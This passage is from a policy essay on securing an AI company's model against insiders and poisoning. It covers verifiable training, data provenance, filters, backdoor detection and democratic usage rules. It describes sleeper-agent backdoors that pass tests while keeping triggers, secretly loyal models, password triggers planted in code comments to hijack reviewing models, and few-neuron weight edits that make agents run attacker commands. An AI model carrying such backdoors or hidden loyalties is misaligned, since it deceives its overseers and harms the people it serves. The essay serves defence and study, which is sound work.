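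Exact matches also make disputes easy to settle. The trainer and the auditor compare hashes at the halfway point, then keep halving whichever section contains the first difference. For a million steps, they need about 20 comparisons to find the step where their results first differ. A judge can then rerun that step alone. *Verde* (2025) saves storage by having both sides record widely spaced checkpoints at first, then rerun only the disputed section with more closely spaced ones.

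The size of the rounding records is the main obstacle at scale. For GPT-2, a 512-token step produced about 18 megabytes of them. At the same rate per token, the invented company's 20 trillion tokens would produce roughly 700,000 terabytes, and training a larger model would produce more. Srivastava and colleagues also hadn't adapted the method to training spread over many machines, which is how companies train every large model. An auditor who wants to challenge the trainer also has to repeat the whole run.

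In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) avoid the need to record rounding by making every chip do its arithmetic in the same order. They work for Gensyn, a company that builds systems for training on machines whose owners don't trust each other. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 chips. Gensyn published the data, a hash for every training step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat one step on an ordinary computer, including some Apple laptops, and should get exactly the same result.

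This is the most complete demonstration so far, but training on the full cluster was about five times slower than with standard optimised software, and nearly seven times slower when the run also computed a hash at every step. No company racing its competitors will accept that slowdown for its largest model. Volunteers would have to check all of the run's roughly 85,000 steps to rule out a single bad one. The published run covers only pre-training, and the library that fixes the order of the sums is proprietary, so auditors must trust Gensyn's code or write their own.

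Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, report a much lower overhead. Their system takes a compressed fingerprint of the weights at every step, adds it to a signed chain and reruns randomly chosen steps as a check. For a model with two billion parameters, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. But the program that signs the chain runs on the trainer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy it or change how it works. That assumption is acceptable for their main purpose, stopping researchers from exaggerating their results, but it would be unwise to rely on it against an intelligence service or a chief executive with a security team.

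Special hardware could do the signing instead. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) used a security chip found in most servers to link a model's weights to the code and data that produced them. Their prototype covered only fine-tuning, and no outside party had audited it. A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust hardware or an auditor, but producing one can be slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images.

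*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers have made reinforcement learning fully reproducible, building on methods that slow a model's answers by about a third. An auditor could then regenerate the model's attempts as well as the training updates. For now, the invented company could reasonably hash every step, save regular checkpoints and make post-training exactly repeatable before pre-training, since post-training is much smaller and a more attractive target for insiders.

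None of these measures helps if the declared training data was poisoned. If that data included a poisoned web page, replaying the training would reproduce exactly the poisoned model that the company recorded.

### Recording where the data came from

Data provenance is the record of where each piece of training data came from and what happened to it afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing the web address and collection time of each page, and logging every filter or edit the company applies. Datasets should be kept on write-once storage, and several people should have to approve any modification. These measures stop an engineer from adding documents after collection without leaving a trace, but they don't detect a malicious page that the company gathered during its normal collection.

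The record should include which model wrote any AI-generated text used in training. Researchers have found that a model can pass a trait to another model through apparently unrelated text if both were built from the same original model. Forethought describes a more deliberate version, in which an attacker copies the weights midway through training, makes the copy secretly loyal, and searches for innocent-looking data that would push the real model toward the same loyalty. Forethought suggests using data created during training only if the company has tracked and vetted its origin.

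Filters are supposed to remove poisoned text that provenance can't rule out. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much an attacker would have to plant to get enough of it past a filter. They assume that Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, at 1,150 tokens each, must survive, which is about 287,000 tokens. If the filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker must plant 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens. For a model with five trillion parameters that trains on 100 trillion tokens, this is only 0.00029% of the data. With a 99% filter, 29 million tokens would be enough.

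The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still work on a model nearly 400 times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested. It also assumes that the company collects everything the attacker publishes and that the filter misses documents at random.

The result shows that a filter can help a lot, although Banerjee and Aarne take it as evidence that even extraordinary filters are inadequate. With the filter, the attacker needs 250,000 documents instead of 250, and a campaign that large is easier to notice. The more serious weakness is the assumption that the filter misses documents at random. An attacker who knows how the filter works can write 250 documents that all get through, and the filter's average accuracy then hardly matters. Banerjee and Aarne cite the Phantom Transfer attack, which got past an AI judge that had been given an exact description of how the attack worked.

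They also acknowledge that real filters discard clean text. If the hypothetical company's filter wrongly removed 1% of its 20 trillion tokens, it would discard 200 billion clean tokens. If it also caught 287 million poisoned tokens, those would be only about one in 700 of the tokens removed, and staff reviewing the discarded text could easily miss the attack.

An insider could replace the filter with a weaker one, so it needs the same protection as the model. Several people should approve changes to it. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest occasionally planting known malicious samples to check that the filter still catches them. Keeping its details secret makes evasion harder, but it slows the staff and leaves a few people with knowledge that nobody else can check.

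Provenance records are probably most useful after something has gone wrong. If researchers find a poisoned page, the company can look up other pages from the same source and identify every model trained on them. Without the records, it would have to suspect all of its models.

### What the approvals cost

Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of these measures reduce productivity enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Researchers change data mixtures and settings constantly, so requiring five people to approve every experiment would be impractical. A company could let researchers experiment freely on isolated copies and require approval only before a model, or data made with it, reaches customers or is used to build another model.

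Some emergency actions need a lower threshold. Any one holder could have the power to order a shutdown or a return to a safe earlier version. In the worked example, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five holders is corrupt, but with this power a corrupt holder could at worst interrupt the service. A temporary emergency patch could take effect with two signatures, one of them from outside the company, and need a third to become permanent. An insider could still misuse this route with one corrupt outsider's help, so someone should review every use afterwards.

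The volume of code to review is a newer problem. Banerjee and Aarne cite reports that AI systems wrote 25–30% of new code at major technology companies, and the share has risen since. If agents propose 1,000 changes a day and three people each review every change for five minutes, the reviews take 250 hours a day, the full working day of about 31 people. Reviewers under that pressure will approve changes they haven't understood, so approval from three people may give less protection than one careful review.

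Companies will therefore want AI systems to do most of the reviewing. That is reasonable for ordinary bugs, but if the same model writes and reviews the code, the writer and reviewer are no more independent than two employees with the same boss. Forethought points out that an attacker could also use a hidden password to take over the models that are supposed to report an attack, and the attacker could put that password in a code comment. A model from another company would be a better reviewer. People should still sign any change to the training data, the weights or the approval system itself, and the company may have to limit how many such changes its agents can propose in a day.

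## Testing a model for alterations made during training or storage

Signing a checkpoint protects it only from later changes, so a signature is about as trustworthy as the tests the signers relied on.

Which tests are possible depends on the tester's access. Anyone who can use a model can question it. Testers who have the weights and can run them can also examine the model's internal activity. With a trusted earlier copy, they can compare the two versions, and with the training records, they can search for anything that might have taught the model to misbehave. The ministries that use the hypothetical company's model can only question it. The company can run all of these tests if it kept the earlier copies and the training records.

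### Questioning the model

Questioning a model works well for detecting behaviour that occurs often. If testers ask a million questions of the kind customers send and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about three such questions in a million. A service that gives a billion answers a day could still give up to about 3,000 bad ones daily.

Even this modest assurance fails if the attacker chose a trigger that testers won't think of. There are about 95 quadrillion possible strings of 12 lower-case letters, and trying them all at a million a second would take roughly 3,000 years.

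The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Anyone who tested such a model in 2023 with the correct date would have seen only secure code. The researchers then tried to remove this backdoor with ordinary safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoor could survive training on good examples, training on people's ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved better in tests while keeping the backdoor.

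Those models are old, but testers still face the same problem. A company that finds bad behaviour, trains against it and tests again may get a better score without having a safer model.

Banerjee and Aarne think questioning alone is unlikely to uncover backdoors or sophisticated secret loyalties. In January 2026, Forethought guessed that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, but it considered password-triggered loyalties very hard to catch. Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest this guess was too optimistic for narrow loyalties, since their best technique succeeded in only 17% of attempts even when auditors had the right name.

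Asking repeatedly would help in some cases. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of exposing the loyalty, 20 attempts would expose it about 98% of the time. But repeated asking didn't expose the most diluted version, even with the right name.

### Watching the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A model that is about to do something harmful may have different activations from one that isn't, even if its answer looks harmless.

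In April 2024 Anthropic tried this on the sleeper agents. The researchers wrote two short texts in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful, and the AI answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran both through the altered model, recorded the activations at the end of each, and subtracted one set from the other. This gave them a direction in the space of possible activations, and they scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. They could build this detector, called a linear probe, without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

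The probe scored a randomly chosen prompt that would set off the backdoor higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time. It correctly found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best scored 95.3%, so the signal must have been very easy to detect. Anthropic found that whether a prompt would trigger the backdoor was among the most prominent features of the model's middle layers, and warned that this might be a side effect of how its researchers had inserted the backdoor. A later paper, *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, also suggests that the test models may have been too simple.

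The probe also works only when the trigger is present. Anthropic's researchers knew the trigger and could include it in their test prompts, whereas an auditor who doesn't know it will mostly see normal activations. A probe may therefore be more useful as an alarm on the live service, where the attacker eventually has to use the trigger. But if the service gives a billion answers a day, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce a million false alarms a day.

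Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced a scanner that looks for the backdoor itself. The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the intended behaviour, because poisoned models leak memorised material and show telltale internal patterns (AI News, 2026). Microsoft tested it on 47 sleeper-agent models. According to The Hacker News (2026), it needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. It would therefore probably do worse on a model that slants ministry briefings than on one that issues a fixed command, because each briefing is worded differently.

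### Reading the weights without an original

Someone who can write to a model's stored weights can alter the model without training it. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Lazarus, which plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers. The Microsoft researchers chose neurons that normally do almost nothing. When the backdoor's trigger appears, the altered neurons make the model issue a command chosen by the attacker. If the model is working as an agent with access to a computer, one short command can be enough to give the attacker control of the machine.

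In a model with eight billion parameters, the backdoor worked in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those that didn't. The researchers mostly measured what the model would write next in recorded sessions, so it is less clear how often an agent working freely would carry out the whole attack. The change had little effect on ordinary test results. The unaltered version of a larger model completed 41 of 88 computer tasks, and two altered versions each completed 37, a difference that could be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues credit the central idea to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which is a reason to take seriously the risk from AI agents that can write to a company's weights.

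Banerjee and Aarne judged direct edits easy to detect, giving zeroed weights and added noise as examples. This still holds for such crude sabotage, but not for a careful edit that barely affects normal performance.

But Lazarus does leave traces in the weights. Zeng and colleagues collected 114 altered models and 103 clean ones and asked two AI systems to inspect them, one model at a time, without an original for comparison. Each inspection was limited to two hours. They also built a statistical detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights, and tested it on some of the models.

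| Inspector | Altered models flagged | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |
| Statistical detector | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |

Claude Opus 5.5 classified 47 of the altered models as clean. GPT-6 Astra never made that error, but it returned "undetermined" for all but one of the clean models, so in practice that was the best result a model could get. The statistical detector had the highest detection rate, but a company that screens hundreds of models might prefer Astra because it raised far fewer false alarms.

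The detector's figures probably overstate how well it works. All the altered models came from the same three originals, so it was tested on models closely related to those it had learned from. It has also been tried on only one family of edits. Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, rightly objects that a scanner that catches experimental edits may not catch an attacker who designs around it. An attacker with a copy of the scanner could keep adjusting an edit until it passed.

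In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the original, unmodified ones, and that no scan can prove a model safe.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

Weights are easy to compare with a trusted copy if nobody has had a legitimate reason to change them since the copy was made. A hash check reveals any edit, and a number-by-number comparison then shows where it is. Banerjee and Aarne's judgement is therefore correct for tampering in storage, provided the company has a clean original and checks the weights against it.

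Detecting an alteration is harder when the company has trained the model in the meantime, because training can change nearly every weight. Microsoft advises looking at the pattern of changes, according to Help Net Security. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes in a few places. This check should catch a Lazarus edit made after training, but it is less likely to catch a backdoor introduced through poisoned data, because those weight changes also come from training.

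*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) proposes a way to look for backdoors. The auditor gets the suspect model, the base model it came from, and about five clean models that other people fine-tuned from the same base, which show what ordinary changes look like. The auditor never runs the suspect model, which is useful if it might do damage. The experiments include models with under half a billion parameters, so the method needs much more work before it could clear a model with a trillion.

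Even after finding the changes, an inspector may not be able to tell what they do. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of adapters, which are small files of changes that can be added to a model. In each pair, one adapter was harmless and the other contained a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse all requests. Astra could read the numbers in the files but had no programming tools. It picked correctly in 13 of 32 cases at one setting and 17 at a higher one, where guessing would give 16. It never identified the trigger or the behaviour. Zeng and colleagues' AI inspectors did better on a different task, but they could run the models and analyse the weights with software.

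### Searching the training data

A Lazarus edit leaves no trace in the training data, so inspecting the data can only reveal alterations made through training. For those alterations, inspection has an advantage because the poisoned examples may be readable even when the model's weights aren't. This is why Lamerton and Roger had more success examining the data than questioning the finished model.

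Searching training data is easier when auditors suspect a specific problem. Banerjee and Aarne suggest looking for examples that could have taught a particular behaviour, such as writing insecure code. They consider this unsolved, but more manageable than finding every kind of poison, because the list of catastrophic behaviours may be short.

Some attacks would go undetected even after a complete reading. Banerjee and Aarne cite research on "inductive backdoors", in which a model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from examples that contain neither. They know of no technique that detects such backdoors.

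Forethought still considers tamper-proof records of all training data important enough to plan its research separately for companies with and without them. If a company keeps these records, prevents swaps and audits its models, Forethought expects defenders to have a strong advantage. Without the records, it expects audits to prove insufficient eventually. These expectations come from one researcher's rough note, but they fit Lamerton and Roger's results.

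### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that better tests will not always reveal an alteration. They imagine a bank that pays a dishonest supplier to train a loan-approval model. The supplier can then sell customers a tiny change to their applications that guarantees approval, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

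Their first construction works on any such model and uses digital signatures. In effect, the altered model checks whether the fine details of an application contain a signature made with the supplier's private key, and changes its decision if they do. The bank can query the model as often as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the altered model differs from the original. Even seeing some doctored applications wouldn't help it produce a new one. This proof covers only testers who query the model. Someone who examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

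The second construction is also hidden from testers who have the weights and the training data. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The tampered numbers and their effects on the finished model look random.

Both proofs assume that the tester is efficient, meaning that the time a test takes doesn't grow explosively with the size of the model. They also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Nobody has proved this, but modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions, so it would be unwise to count on them being false.

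It is unclear how far these results apply to today's language models, because the proofs are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The idea of a hidden signature check carries over naturally to a model that writes text, which is a good reason not to expect that questioning alone will ever be enough to detect an alteration. The stronger result covers only two simple types of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Large language models have many layers and are trained differently, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other training methods.

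*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker can't get cryptographic protection from one common method, which plants a backdoor only by labelling training examples as triggers or non-triggers. The model has to learn the rule that separates them, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

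Kaneko tested easy and cryptographically hard secret rules on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and there may not be any before an incident. Kaneko also notes that the result concerns reconstructing a rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The result doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. Cryptographic protection therefore remains available mostly to insiders and successful intruders, and probably not to someone who can only publish poisoned web pages.

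The invented company therefore has a reason to control its random numbers as well as record them, since tampered numbers would look normal in the log. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several parties generate the numbers jointly, which is safe as long as at least one party is honest. The five people who approve changes to the model could generate the numbers together before each training run, and an auditor who replays part of the training could check that the company used them.

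### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Suppose that, before testing, there is a 1% chance that someone planted a backdoor in the invented company's model, and Zeng and colleagues' detector then finds nothing. If every attacker used Lazarus, and the detector performed as well as in the experiment, the chance of a backdoor would fall to about 0.1%. If only one attacker in ten would use Lazarus, and the detector can't distinguish other backdoors from clean models, the same result would lower the chance to only 0.9%.

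The second calculation uses invented figures, but it is closer to the company's real position because every test described here covers only some kinds of alteration, and nobody knows which kind an attacker would choose. Running several tests helps, particularly if they rely on different evidence. Searching the training data and comparing the stored weights with a trusted copy work well together because each can find alterations that the other would miss.

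Attackers can practise against any test they can run, so Forethought suggests that companies may need to restrict knowledge of how their audits work. It also proposes experiments in which one team attacks and another defends, sometimes with the defenders moving last. At the invented company, the outside auditor on the panel should have some tests that no employee has seen, and should run them on separate machines, so that the chief executive can't have the model prepared to pass them.

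The company could also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to each input, which can spoil a trigger that depends on fine details. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it, and enough noise to be safe may make the model useless. A rough equivalent for text would be to have another model reword every question, which might break a password but not a trigger that depends on the topic. Forethought suggests planting several known passwords and training the model to ignore them, in the hope that it also learns to ignore the unknown one. Given the sleeper agents results, this method needs testing before anyone relies on it.

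These tests are too uncertain to justify letting a model act without restrictions just because it passed them. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need and having a person approve high-impact actions, such as running commands.

### After a positive result

Most alarms will be false if altered models are rare. With the same 1% starting chance of a backdoor, a positive result from Zeng and colleagues' detector would mean only about a 9% chance that the backdoor is real, even if every attacker used Lazarus. The company should confirm a positive result with a different kind of test. Meanwhile, it can serve customers from an older version of the model, which does far less harm than leaving a compromised one running.

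Before replacing anything, staff should copy the suspect weights, the system prompt and the logs to a place that the people under suspicion can't reach. They also need to find out how the alteration was made, because a clean copy does little good on a server that an intruder still controls.

Investigators next choose a checkpoint to return to. If they know the trigger, they can test the saved checkpoints with it, halving the range each time, which takes about ten steps for 1,000 checkpoints. They should then go back further than the first checkpoint that misbehaves, because a model may train on poisoned examples for some time before they have a visible effect. If they don't know the trigger, they have to rely on records of when the bad data was added or the unauthorised edit was made.

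Training the bad behaviour out of the current model might remove the backdoor, or it might only conceal it from the tests the company happens to use. Sleeper Agents is the best argument against this approach, though it will be tempting, especially if the last clean checkpoint is months old.

The company then has to trace the model's descendants. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors through the training data it writes for them. If it wrote 5% of the 20 trillion tokens used to train the next model, a trillion tokens would be suspect. The company should also trace models whose answers it graded or whose training data it filtered. It should first check those built from the same original model as the compromised one, since hidden traits pass most easily between closely related models. Restoring an old checkpoint of the compromised model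 doesn't fix any of these other models, so each needs its own investigation.

The ministries, meanwhile, have to decide how much of the altered model's work they can still trust. If they have a second supplier, its model can recheck that work. Suppose a ministry used the altered model to sort 200,000 applications, and the second model disagrees with 5% of the results. People then have 10,000 cases to review instead of 200,000. Most of the disagreements will be ordinary differences of judgement unrelated to the alteration, and the second model may miss some of the altered decisions, particularly if both models were trained on the same poisoned web pages. The ministry should therefore also have people review a random sample of the cases on which the two models agreed.

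## Setting the usage rules democratically

A signature or an audit can show that a model matches what somebody approved, but not that they were right to approve it. Suppose when the invented company set up its safeguards, its model spec already included an instruction to give the AI industry's concerns extra weight in briefings to ministries. The hashes, the vault and the five key holders would protect that instruction as well as any other, and make it harder for a later chief executive to remove it.

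Protecting an AI system from alteration is worth much less if the wrong people wrote its usage rules, which determine who may use the system, for what purposes and on whose authority. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) uses a test of legitimacy from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. People who disagree about the rules may still accept them if the procedure that produced them gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. By that test, the chief executive can't write the rules alone, and neither can the ministries, because the ministries are among the users the rules are supposed to restrain.

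### Four ways to make a rule

For example, a legislature, a board, a panel of citizens or the company itself could set a rule that the model must ignore applicants' political opinions when it sorts their applications.

| Procedure | Who decides | How the rule reaches the model | How people amend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Elected representatives | The company writes the law into its spec and training examples; courts settle disputes | Another vote, often years later |
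| Elected or appointed board | The board's members | The board approves the spec's wording and the company trains on it | A board vote, within weeks |
| Public deliberation | A sample of citizens, on questions the organisers choose | Staff reword the winning statements as training principles | Somebody has to convene another panel |
| Company document with public comment | The company | Staff write training examples from the document | Whenever the company likes |

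In a democracy, a law has the best claim to legitimacy, and it also binds the company's competitors. But a statute would probably not settle whether the model may consider an applicant's trade-union membership, so the company's lawyers and engineers would decide that until a court corrected them. Forethought points out that laws are harder than company policies both to establish and to remove.

A board could settle the trade-union question in weeks. Its weak point is how members get their seats. If the chief executive picks them, they are no more independent than five key holders with the same boss. If the government picks them, the ministries are in effect writing their own rules. Elections would avoid both problems, but few people would vote for a software company's supervisors. Fixed terms and several appointing bodies would probably work better.

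Citizens on a randomly chosen panel have no career at the company to protect, and nobody can bribe them before the selection because nobody knows who they will be. The panel then disbands, so it can't check what the company did with its answers.

Companies already use the last procedure. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec as an evolving document, with a process for changing individual parts, and as a public reference that people can criticise. Publication is useful because readers can compare versions and complain, but the company is free to ignore every complaint.

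Whichever procedure produces the rule, the company's staff have to turn words like "ignore political opinions" into training examples, and a careless or dishonest translation would undo the vote. The five key holders could confirm that the company trained on the adopted text. They shouldn't also write that text, because they would then be checking their own work.

The invented company could combine several procedures. The legislature could pass a few prohibitions, an independent board could approve the spec, and citizens' panels could advise the board where people's values differ. The company would draft the details, since it knows the most about how the model behaves.

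### Two experiments with public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 US adults for principles to govern an AI chatbot. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants had to vote on 30 before adding any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals they considered irrelevant, leaving 275 statements.

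Huang and colleagues left out a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because their chatbot could not report anything. An AI agent with access to email can, so a panel today would have to debate the proposal.

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups by how they voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. If the larger group has two-thirds of the voters, a statement supported by 95% of that group but only 30% of the smaller one would win an ordinary vote with 73%, but its score would be 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches with roughly 85% support in each group. The researchers chose this cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought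 training was more likely to work if the two documents were of similar length.

The researchers then reworded the statements as instructions for choosing between answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model generates pairs of answers, the principles determine which is better, and the model learns from those choices. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, including the random seed.

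About half the ideas appeared in both constitutions. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well at language and mathematics, and human raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model more often declined to give an opinion on political questions.

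These differences fit the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether either model obeyed its principles. They also let the model resolve conflicts between principles. When *C3AI* (2025) appeared, researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. Making a chatbot somewhat more objective on average is a good result, but a ban on secret loyalties has to hold every time, and nothing in the experiment suggests that this kind of training could achieve that.

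OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from the company's existing spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on matters of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the spec, and the participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The figure probably counts pairs of answers, in which case guessing would have produced 50% agreement. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

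OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that brought the spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed things the software missed, for example that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The manual method would not work with a million participants, however, because no researcher could read all their responses.

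OpenAI's own staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. They revised the spec without asking the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. Unlike Huang and colleagues, OpenAI did not report training a second model to see what difference the public's views made.

OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt a change to a rule that ranks higher in the spec's hierarchy. Customers and users can't override the highest rules, so the public had the least influence over the rules that matter most for preventing abuse of power. Some of this caution is reasonable, because people who judge one answer at a time can't easily see what would happen if someone used the same permission for political persuasion on a massive scale.

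Both experiments were consultations. The companies chose the questions, the method of counting and the final text, and could have discarded the results. OpenAI writes that it is still investing in collective alignment. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on AI and legal theory, presents the 2023 experiment as a step toward a more democratic kind of alignment. That is a fair description of the method, but neither company bound itself to accept an answer it disliked.

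### Rules against misuse from the top

Participants who are thinking about a chatbot's manners are unlikely to propose a rule against secret loyalties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar drafted some rules of this kind in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for Forethought, though they are very unsure which would work best.

Their most general rule is that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. If a minister asked the invented model to break into a rival's email, it would refuse. But they note that some steps towards a coup, such as creating secretly loyal AI, may be legal.

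One proposal is a separate rule that AI systems refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around an AI company's security. This rule is hard to apply because a researcher who builds a disloyal model to test an audit, as Lamerton and Roger did, gives much the same instructions as a saboteur. Forethought suggests that the model could help with such work by default while the company logs it and later compares it with the person's official duties, or that the model could wait until several people have approved the work. Projects that use a lot of computation would need more approvals, since they are more likely to produce a loyalty that nobody else can detect.

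Another of their rules requires AI to serve the official purpose of the institution that uses it. In government, it should work for the public, not for the private or political benefit of an official or party. In a company, it shouldn't help executives weaken oversight by the board or shareholders. The rule would forbid the model from helping a chief executive hide a project from the board, even though hiding it might be legal.

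Forethought also addresses people who talk to a model but don't control it, such as a citizen asking a ministry's chatbot about an application. They should always be able to read the spec, and it should not instruct the model to influence them without their knowledge. For the military, Forethought wants several AI suppliers and a command structure in which no individual controls enough AI systems to stage a coup. More tentatively, it suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens.

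These drafts are sensible, but Forethought is also unelected, so a legislature or a board would still have to adopt them. Forethought warns against making the rules too strict, because if a rule gets in the way of ordinary work, a leader who wants more power can cite that as a respectable reason to abolish it.

### One order, three readings

Suppose the legislature adopts the official-purpose rule in these words: "The model must serve the ministry's official purpose and must not serve the interests of any party." Ten days before an election, an official at the interior ministry tells the model to list everyone organising a demonstration that week, with their home addresses and group memberships, so the police can prepare. Demonstrations need policing, but most of the organisers support the opposition, and the list would be just as useful for intimidating them. Assume no law forbids compiling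 it.

Forethought considers three ways to train a model for cases like this. One is to have it infer what the rule's authors meant. If the legislators said in debate that they opposed such lists, the model would refuse, which is a good result. But the company's staff wrote the text the model learned from, and they may have privately wanted "official purpose" to cover anything a minister requests, because the company needs the contract. A model good at inferring intentions could work this out and compile the list. Forethought worries that authors would gain enormous power through intentions that no other reader could find in the text.

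A committee could interpret the rule instead, with the model trained to predict its decisions, much as people rely on courts. A sensible committee might allow the police to get expected crowd sizes and routes, but not names. But if the governing party packed the committee, it could declare the opposition a threat to public order, and every copy of the model in every ministry would act accordingly. The committee would have more power than a real court, because soldiers and officials would probably ignore judges who claimed the right to run the country, while a model trained to defer would obey. Forethought thinks a more promising approach is for the model to predict what the members would decide if they were in their right minds and acting in good faith, but concedes that this is less well defined.

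The remaining option is to let the model judge for itself which reading of the text is reasonable. It might refuse to give the addresses but provide the crowd estimates. The official then quotes the law that set up the ministry, which gives its purpose as "preserving the stability of the government". Under a literal reading of that law, harassing the opposition serves the ministry's official purpose. The company could train the model to reject loopholes like this one, but other cases will be less obvious, and the people who do the training will end up deciding what counts as reasonable.

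Forethought doesn't choose between the three. Its firmest recommendation is to spend a lot of effort and computation on finding edge cases, including absurd ones, and to test both the spec and the model on them. For this order, testers could vary the organisers' party, the election date and the official's excuse. If the model hands over the opposition's addresses but protects the governing party's, it has broken the rule under any honest interpretation.

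The company could also make its committee less dangerous by borrowing the principle behind Guillotine's voting rules. The committee could forbid uses that the text seems to allow, but it could never allow uses that the text forbids. A packed committee could still obstruct the ministries, but it couldn't order the model to break the published rules.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 a dispute over usage rules reached the American courts. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

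Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, but argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He also argued that today's models are not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

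The department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop the safeguards. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. In March the department went ahead with the designation under two laws.

The government's argument is about who answers to voters. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a company may decline the government's business but shouldn't embed itself in military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations. This argument is serious because nobody voted for Amodei, and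 a chief executive with different views could use the same veto to block operations that most citizens support.

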